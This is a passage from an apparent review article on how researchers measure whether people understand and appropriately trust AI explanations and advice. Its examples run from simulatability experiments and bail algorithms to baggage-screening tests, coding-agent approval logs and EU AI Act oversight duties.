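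In one study, 32 undergraduates were trained to predict the outputs of two models, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and another that judged whether people earned more than $50,000. The students made predictions before and after seeing one of five types of explanation. Lists of weighted features improved predictions of the income model by 11 percentage points (95 percent interval about 2 to 20). Explanations that showed similar cases improved counterfactual predictions, which are predictions of how a model would respond to a changed input, by about 10 points (interval 1 to 18). No other improvement was clear, and with 20 comparisons, about one should look significant by chance.

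One of their failures shows why an accurate explanation may not help. The model rated a review positive, and the explanation was a rule that the model usually rates reviews containing "bittersweet" positive. The researchers then changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and replaced two other words. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help students predict how the model would rate the new version. The students' ratings of the explanations also didn't reliably predict which ones would help them.

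Some tests let people say that they can't tell what the model will output. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls an explanation precise if the outputs that people infer from it match the model's real outputs, and generalisable if it also reveals how the model handles other inputs. Precision and generalisability can differ widely. For example, a person who predicts the model's output correctly for four of ten new films and can't tell for the other six has made no mistakes, but the explanation helped with fewer than half of the films. Hase and Bansal required an answer on every case so that narrow explanations wouldn't look better than they were.

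Explanations can raise people's confidence without much improving their predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Hong and Roth count the accuracy gain as an improvement, though a change that small over 700 predictions could be due to chance. Some explanations seem to have misled people. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

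*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could predict the failures of a model that forecasts a household's electricity use. The judges, language models standing in for people, estimated whether the error in each forecast was under 5 percent, 5 to 15, 15 to 30, or higher. They were right 42 percent of the time with the model's data, feature weights and past performance, and 39 percent when they also had a written explanation. Neither score shows that the judges knew where the model would fail, because 29 of the 60 errors fell between 5 and 15 percent, and a judge who always chose that range would have been right 48 percent of the time.

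Language models are cheaper than human participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can predict another model's output without using the explanation. When they do, a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped.

### How correct an explanation needs to be

Developers often score explanations by how closely they match the model's real reasoning, assuming that a closer match means better understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by asking 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify jagged curves.

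The researchers added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place in each curve. Other peaks and valleys of similar size made it hard to find, but a heat map showed where to look. The map didn't show whether the feature was a peak or a valley, so people had to combine it with the curve. Four groups of about 50 people saw maps with different accuracy, in which the highlighted area overlapped the true location by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

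| Overlap with the true location | Correct predictions | People who named the rule afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50 percent. People did clearly worse when the heat map's overlap was 70 or 55 percent than when it was fully correct. The effect at 85 percent is uncertain and could be anything from a drop of 15 points to a gain of 2. Scores differed little between 70 and 55 percent, so improving a poor explanation by that much might not help anyone.

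The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80 percent of the curves, while many others scored close to chance. At the two lowest levels of heat map correctness, nobody got more than 75 percent right.

Of those 23 good predictors, only 12 could name the rule. Nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have known the rule without being able to put it into words, or they may have learned to use the heat map without forming an accurate idea of how the AI decided. A single question can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it is safer to treat prediction and description as different parts of comprehension.

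People's own reports of how well they understood the AI were less useful. With fully correct heat maps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how it worked. At 70 percent overlap, 40 percent still agreed, and at 55 percent overlap, 37 percent did, although both groups predicted the AI hardly better than chance. Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment doesn't show whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help them.

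### When prediction tests and ratings mislead

Being able to predict a model is different from using that ability to make decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a *proxy task*, a simplified stand-in for the real task, with actual decisions. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would decide that a plate of food contained at least a certain share of fat. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the plates themselves, 65 of them with both advice and explanations from the AI. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. The explanations were either photos of four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

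| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decision task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: correct when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction scores did not show that similar plates would help people catch errors. In the decision task, people rated their trust in the AI higher with the ingredient lists than with the similar plates, but caught fewer of its errors. They felt they understood the AI about equally well with either explanation. In Spillner and colleagues' comparison of one-step and two-step procedures, reported trust was also only weakly related to behaviour.

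Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI from it, but they can accept the AI's advice without doing so. People in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so those making real decisions may have trusted the AI instead of studying the lists. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, most preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them think harder, though 11 people are too few to be sure.

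The better decisions people made when shown similar plates don't prove comprehension either. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who knows food can see the mistake when photos of fries appear beside the churros, even without knowing how the AI works.

### Explanations with nothing in them

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed without being given a reason, and 94 percent agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush. But 93 percent also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

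Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, found signs of a similar effect in software. They asked 30 people to use an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. One group saw real explanations, another saw empty ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and a third saw none. The first two groups gave similar trust ratings, mostly higher than the third group's. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the third group chose it, but 4 of 10 people in each of the other groups did. The groups were very small, but the result suggests that empty explanations may change decisions as well as ratings.

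*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment on whether people learn from AI explanations. In it, 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim a US state pension. A useful explanation was that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. An empty one was that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". In a later test without help, people's answers were off by an average of 2.5 years after useful explanations, 3.1 after empty ones and 2.9 after none. People were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty.

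Bad explanations can also lower people's trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised reported trust, and nonsensical ones lowered it when the system was 76 percent accurate. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

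These results may be compatible, because a senseless explanation gives the reader a reason for doubt and an empty sentence doesn't. But this doesn't explain the result of *My, my, how can I resist you?*, in which Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs, and fewer people followed the AI. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, so perhaps they felt little need for advice.

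Studies that rely on ratings are the most vulnerable to this problem. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that perceived understanding and trust both rose when a language model added written explanations to visual ones. The study compared this combination with the visual explanations alone, so uninformative text of the same length might also have raised both ratings.

### Whether the cause of good behaviour matters

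Benk and Sokol argue that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts are different. For example, researchers have used the number of times people follow an AI's predictions as evidence of both. Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, so one number used for both can't show when they differ, such as when someone follows a prediction without trusting it.

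The same objection applies to comprehension. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cautions against taking the rise in appropriate reliance in its experiment as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

The best reply is that oversight requires only the right behaviour, whatever its cause. A patient benefits equally whether the clinician rejects a wrong diagnosis because of the marker, the lungs or a lucky hunch. On this view, researchers can measure decisions without measuring attitudes or understanding.

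This reply is convincing only while the model and its use stay the same. Suppose two clinicians each catch 15 of the marker model's 20 errors, one by checking for markers and the other by reading the lungs. If the developer retrains the model to ignore markers, its remaining errors will have other causes, and only the second clinician's method will still work. If the hospital instead uses the old model for a disease too faint for either clinician to see, only the first will have any way to spot its errors. Their identical scores don't predict these differences, so the cause of a score matters to anyone who wants to apply the result beyond the test conditions.

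### Comparisons that isolate comprehension

To find the cause, researchers need cases in which knowledge of the task and knowledge of the model lead to different decisions, but many experiments don't include them. In Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring experiment, finding the algorithm's mistake meant comparing the chart with the CV, which took both kinds of knowledge. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the simulated AI was always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was also a correct guide to the task. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

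Three comparisons could test for comprehension using X-rays. In the first, the researcher swaps explanations between cases, so that a film appears with the heat map from another film. In the second, people can detect errors only from the explanation. The films are too faint to read, and the heat map highlights the lung when the AI's diagnosis is right and the marker on the film when it is wrong. In the third, people can detect errors only from the film. The heat map always highlights the lung, but the film clearly shows when the diagnosis is wrong.

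The table gives the predicted results for two clinicians who read films equally well and have time to look. Only one of them understands what the heat map shows about the model.

| Comparison | Measure | Understands the model | Does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations swapped | Response time | Longer than with the matching heat map | No change |
| | Error detection | Reports that the heat map does not fit | Reports nothing |
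| | Overrides | Less often correct where the heat map had helped | No change |
| Errors visible only in the explanation | Response time | Longer on wrong advice | Same on right and wrong advice |
| | Error detection | d′ well above 0 | d′ near 0 |
| | Overrides | Mostly justified, but not always correct | No better than random |
| Errors visible only in the data | Response time | Longer on wrong advice | Longer on wrong advice |
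| | Error detection | d′ well above 0 | d′ well above 0 |
| | Overrides | Mostly correct | Mostly correct |

Suppose the second and third comparisons each include 20 wrong and 20 right diagnoses. When the errors are visible in the data, both clinicians reject 14 wrong diagnoses and 4 right ones, for a d′ of 1.37. When the errors are visible only in the explanation, the clinician who understands the model does as well as before, but the other rejects 6 wrong diagnoses and 6 right ones, for a d′ of 0. If the researcher pooled all 80 films, that clinician would have a d′ of 0.67 and would seem to understand the model fairly well.

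Overrides are the weakest evidence in the second comparison because the faint film doesn't show what is wrong with the patient. The researcher should therefore ask whether the advice seems sound before asking for a final diagnosis.

The model can also be right for a bad reason, as when it diagnoses pneumonia from a marker on the film and the patient does have pneumonia. A clinician who understands the model may well reject that diagnosis, and the usual scoring would count this as a false alarm. Including such films and scoring them separately would show whether the clinician responds to the model's reasoning or to some other sign that the answer is wrong.

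If a swapped heat map colours an area outside the body, anyone can see that something is wrong. Researchers should use swapped maps that look normal on their own, so that clinicians can detect the mismatch only by comparing the map with the film.

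## Measuring calibration in working systems

Swapping heat maps between films works only when a researcher chooses the cases and knows the answers. A hospital checking its own clinicians usually has neither advantage. It may learn months later, from a biopsy or a second scan, whether a diagnosis was right, but mostly for patients whom somebody decided to investigate further. A patient sent home with a missed tumour may go to another hospital or never come back.

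The delay is mainly a nuisance, because the hospital can score the decisions later. The missing outcomes are worse, because the decision itself determines which are missing. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and bail decisions are the standard example.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

A bail judge in the United States decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. In many courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. If the judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the court finds out what happens, but if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, the court never learns what that person would have done if released.

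Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 16 (20 percent) commit misconduct. An algorithm that also released 80 would have chosen 70 of the same people, plus 10 whom the judge detained. Of the 70, 12 committed misconduct, and anywhere from none to all of the other 10 might have done so if released. The algorithm's misconduct rate could therefore be as low as 12/80 (15 percent) or as high as 22/80 (27.5 percent), so we can't tell whether the judge did better.

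The 10 might not have behaved like the 70, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the algorithm couldn't take into account, such as a threat to a witness. The algorithm's misconduct rate would be about 17 percent, lower than the judge's, if the two groups behaved alike, but the judge did better if 5 of the 10 would have committed misconduct.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, but some outcomes were missing. Under the best and worst possible assumptions about those outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

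The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released more of them than others. These differences make it possible to estimate how much misconduct would occur if an algorithm released everyone below a certain risk score. Suppose that, among defendants below that score, judges who release 80 percent see 14 percent of them commit misconduct, and judges who release 90 percent see 16 percent. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 percent gives an estimate of 18 percent.

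Repeating this for many risk scores gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. This penalises a judge for releasing the wrong people, but not for being more lenient than the algorithm. Guo and colleagues' framework similarly separates how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it.

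The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

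The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants, so the override rate would not have identified them. The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

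These results depend on extending the line correctly and on judges pursuing only their legal aim of releasing most people while keeping misconduct low. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other ways of extending the line and other definitions of misconduct. But their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the top 10 percent reliably, so a court couldn't use them to decide whose overrides to allow. Every judge also saw the risk factors behind the scores, so the study can't show whether seeing them helped.

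Judges may also follow an algorithm more or less often for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

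In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for some decisions, perhaps because a judge can point to the recommendation if a release goes badly. A court that treated its override log as a record of trust would misread both the rise in lenient decisions and the change in consequences.

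### A fault in child-welfare scores

Sometimes a working system produces known errors by accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scored the risk to the children in each call from 1 to 20. The workers decided whether to "screen in" a call, that is, send someone to investigate. For the highest-risk calls, the tool displayed a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

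The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a record of past events. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with those the workers had seen.

Workers screened in 66 percent of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66 percent includes the mislabelled calls, so the rate for correctly labelled calls must be somewhat higher. Workers still followed the wrong label more often than not, perhaps partly because getting a supervisor to approve an exception took effort.

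They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Scores that were too high made a clear difference to their decisions only in the top range. The Greek teachers who corrected proposed grades also responded differently depending on the direction of the error.

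De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test these decisions against the truth about each child. They treated the recalculated score as correct, so a worker who "caught" an error had agreed with the score the model would have produced without the fault, which could also be wrong. They also checked what social workers did after investigating. Among families in the same range of displayed scores, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15 percent of the others. This supports the workers' judgement, but the outcome exists only for families they chose to investigate, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

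The tool showed a score but no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, since a worker could have seen a zero for a family with a long history. But they suggest workers might also have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records. Access to those records and years of practice reading them without a score probably explain much of the workers' success. A worker trained after the tool arrived might do less well.

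### Planted threats in airport baggage

Employers can also create cases with known answers. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. When a screener suspects a prohibited item and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If the screener misses a planted item, the system notifies them.

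The airport can therefore measure each screener's hit rate during ordinary work, without waiting for a real bomb. According to *Threat Image Projection*, Rapiscan Systems' description of its software, managers can also see misses, alarms on bags without a planted image, and decision times. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

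False alarms are harder to count. Real weapons are rare, so most alarms on bags without a planted image are false, but screeners sometimes find a real penknife or bottle. The hit rate also depends on the images. A gun seen end-on or hidden behind a laptop is harder to find than one lying flat in a half-empty bag, so two equally good screeners can get different scores from a short run of images.

Collecting enough images takes time. If a screener catches 40 of 50 planted items, the observed hit rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 69 to 91 percent. If 2 percent of bags contain a planted image, collecting those 50 takes 2,500 bags.

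The inserted images also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate a representative sample. The screeners judged that 24 percent of the images had visible flaws from the insertion, 26 percent showed unrealistic situations, and 34 percent had at least one of these problems. If, for example, screeners caught 95 percent of the unrealistic images and 75 percent of the others, their overall hit rate would be 82 percent, overstating their ability to find realistic threats by 7 points. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the method still serves its purpose because screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic.

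Despite these flaws, planted images can answer questions that ordinary records can't. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting images at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says that little is known about how their performance changes over that time. An airport with a steady supply of planted images could compare hit rates in the first and last five minutes of each session.

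Threat image projection measures how well screeners find weapons, not how well they judge an AI's advice. A hospital could adapt it by occasionally replacing one of the AI's correct diagnoses with a wrong one, then revealing the change as soon as the clinician has answered and before anyone treats the patient. The hospital would have to plant errors sparingly, because clinicians who see too many may trust the model less than its accuracy warrants, or watch it more closely than they would without the test. For example, if the model is wrong on 2 percent of films and the hospital plants errors on another 2 percent, clinicians see twice as many errors as the model makes.

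### Security analysts and explained alerts

Security operations centres are teams that watch a company's network and sort through alarms, most of them false. Analysts must decide quickly whether each alarm is real, so explanations could help them a great deal. But most of the evidence is about what analysts say they want.

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 analysts and interviewed 24. Analysts wanted short summaries with evidence and next steps, and many ignored detailed charts while sorting alarms. They were also willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Rastogi and colleagues take this as support for better explanations, but it could equally be a warning that analysts may accept a poor model if it comes with good explanations.

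The same paper briefly describes a pilot in which analysts sorted ten alerts. With explanations adapted to their role, average time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and their trust matched the model's confidence 82 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for basic explanations. The description omits the number of participants. Matching the model's confidence is a sign of calibrated trust only if the model is right about as often as its confidence implies.

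*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of analysts using a live system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The researchers added explanations to a malware detector used by a team of 11. A bar chart showed which features of a file had pushed the detector towards "malicious" or "benign". The researchers logged activity for 36 days before the change and 43 days after.

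Analysts promoted only 17 of the detector's 2,834 alerts for further investigation. They opened the old explanation tool in 2 of 9 promoted cases and the new one in 2 of 8. The explanations were in a different program from the one analysts used to record their decisions, and checking the detector's reasoning was not part of their job. Only one of the 11 analysts answered the trust questionnaire.

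Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that the explanations did not improve accuracy, but their log mainly records whether analysts agreed with the detector. Analysts agreed in 15 of the 17 cases and disagreed in one, and in the remaining case the detector was uncertain. The log also doesn't show whether any of the 2,817 alerts that nobody promoted involved real malware.

Response times were no more informative. Among cases where analysts opened an explanation, the average time to close rose from 85 to 724 minutes, but there were only two such cases in each period, and one had stayed open for almost a day. One case without an explanation had stayed open for 21 days. These times included nights, weekends and waiting for colleagues, whereas response times in a laboratory mostly cover reading and deciding.

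Replaying old cases avoids some of these problems because the team already knows what caused each case. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases that the analysts' own centre had handled weeks earlier. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to say whether each alarm was real and why.

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83 percent. They identified 19 of 24 real threats and dismissed 41 of 48 false alarms. But they gave a correct reason for only 22 of their 60 right decisions. In one case, 11 of the 12 correctly dismissed an alarm set off by a software developer's ordinary activity, but only one could explain what had caused it. Analysts with more experience or confidence did not reliably give better reasons.

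The study involved no AI, and the analysts wrote the explanations themselves. It is still relevant because it found that professionals working on their own network can make the right decision without showing in their explanations that they understood the case. Some may have known more than they managed to write in five minutes per case. If a centre later gave the same analysts an AI and found that they were right 83 percent of the time, it could not assume that they understood the AI, or even that they had needed it.

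Simulated attacks are another way to get known answers. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) simulates attacks on drones and records operators' decisions before and after they see the explanations, so it can calculate RAIR and RSR. Simulations are less realistic than live operations, however. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of 119 publications and other records, calls for tests that better represent real operations.

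### Estimating trust during use

All these methods measure calibration after the event. A system that could estimate a person's trust while they worked might step in before they acted on bad advice. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that tries to do this and tested it with 15 people on hiring, financial and legal tasks.

After each answer, the software updates two numbers between 0 and 1. One estimates the person's trust, based about 85 percent on whether they accept the chatbot's answers and 15 percent on their ratings. The other estimates how trustworthy the chatbot is. If the trust estimate is higher by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the software counts this as over-trust and shows a warning. If the trust estimate is lower by the same margin, the software counts this as under-trust.

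In the test, a hidden observer sometimes instructed the chatbot to give a flawed answer, correct a mistake or add an explanation, and marked each event as evidence for or against the chatbot's trustworthiness. The 15 sessions produced 144 recorded steps.

When people were over-trusting, corrections narrowed the gap between their trust and the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness in all 6 cases, while explanations that added background information narrowed it in only 1 of 4. The scoring largely determined this result, because a correction counted as good evidence about the chatbot and so always raised the trustworthiness estimate, while background information never did. The estimate of people's trust rose after 3 of the 6 corrections and 3 of the 4 explanations.

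So the corrections closed the gap mostly by raising the chatbot's score towards the person's trust. A corrected answer is an improvement, but the person may be no better at spotting the next mistake. Trust rose after explanations, as we would expect if the explanations made the chatbot look more competent. However, four cases are very weak evidence, and the observer chose when to intervene.

The gap is also hard to interpret because, as with trust questionnaires, nothing shows that people's trust and the chatbot's score are on matching scales. Ding and colleagues set the chatbot's starting score at 0.925, its result on a general knowledge test, while people's starting trust averaged 0.658, so every session began in "under-trust". With these settings, the software found something to fix in 103 of the 144 steps.

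Timing caused another error. In one session, the observer planted a flaw in an answer, which lowered the chatbot's score to 0.492 while the participant's trust was 0.876. The software recorded severe over-trust before the participant had seen the flawed answer. Their trust fell to 0.650 after they saw it.

The estimate of users' trust did not change after 16 of 25 planted flaws, nor after the warning alone in 21 of 26 over-trusting steps. Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of their design, not of people's behaviour. For the next version, they suggest tasks with options of independently known quality, so that choosing a worse option can count as the user's mistake. Such tasks would require a ground truth, which the running estimate was meant to do without.

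### Approvals and interruptions of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. The person supervising an agent can often approve each step, let the agent continue without asking, or interrupt it. The software logs all of this, which gives companies far more behavioural data than any experiment on trust does.

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when needed.

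That is plausible, but the same figures would appear if experienced users had grown careless about approvals and then had to interrupt more often to limit the damage. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors, such as when the agent is slow or they have thought of something to add. And experienced users may give the agent different tasks. To distinguish these explanations, someone has to judge whether the actions people allowed were safe and correct, and whether the ones they stopped were unsafe or wrong.

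Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, and its users reject 100. Experts review all 100 rejected actions and a random 500 of the 9,900 that users approved. They find that 60 of the rejected actions were bad, along with 5 of the 500 approved ones. Scaling up the 5 gives an estimate of 99 bad actions that users let through:

| | Bad actions | Good actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected | 60 | 40 |
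| Approved (estimated) | 99 | 9,801 |

Users caught only 60 of about 159 bad actions, a hit rate of 38 percent, although 60 percent of their rejections were justified. The log alone would have shown only an approval rate of 99 percent. The hit rate is a rough estimate, because finding 5 bad actions in a sample of 500 is consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 21 to 65 percent. Reviewing more of the riskiest actions, such as those that delete data, would make the estimate more useful.

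Rejected actions create the same gap as detained defendants, since nobody sees what would have happened if the action had run or the defendant had been released. Unlike courts, software reviewers can often fill this gap by running the rejected command on an isolated copy of the system. This works less well for an agent that sends emails or places orders, because the result depends on how other people respond. Sessions in which the agent approves its own actions are a harder problem. The user makes no decision about each step, so the log looks the same whether the user watched closely and saw nothing wrong or wasn't watching at all.

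### What EU law asks of overseers

The law may eventually require more of this evidence. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

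In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Measures of error detection, comprehension and overrides could test the abilities that Article 14 describes, but the article sets no minimum for any of those abilities. A developer could supply a heat map, a training video about over-reliance and a stop button, and argue that it had complied. The experiments with heat maps give little reason to assume that clinicians would then catch more errors.

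Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act should require only awareness of over-reliance instead of regulating the risk directly. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people use AI. Ben Green (2022) goes further and proposes that agencies be required to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Green based this on a review of 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect. One way to produce that evidence would be to treat oversight as a detection task, as Langer and colleagues propose.

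European aviation rules already come close to such a test for baggage screeners, since they attach consequences to a measured hit rate. A regulator could ask a hospital to run a similar test with planted wrong diagnoses, under normal workloads and with the explanations clinicians usually see. The test would also need to limit false alarms, or clinicians could pass by rejecting nearly everything. An airport screener who stops every bag soon causes a queue that a supervisor will notice, but a clinician who overrides too many correct diagnoses may cause no visible trouble. Whoever sets the limit would have to decide how many rejected correct diagnoses are acceptable for each error caught.
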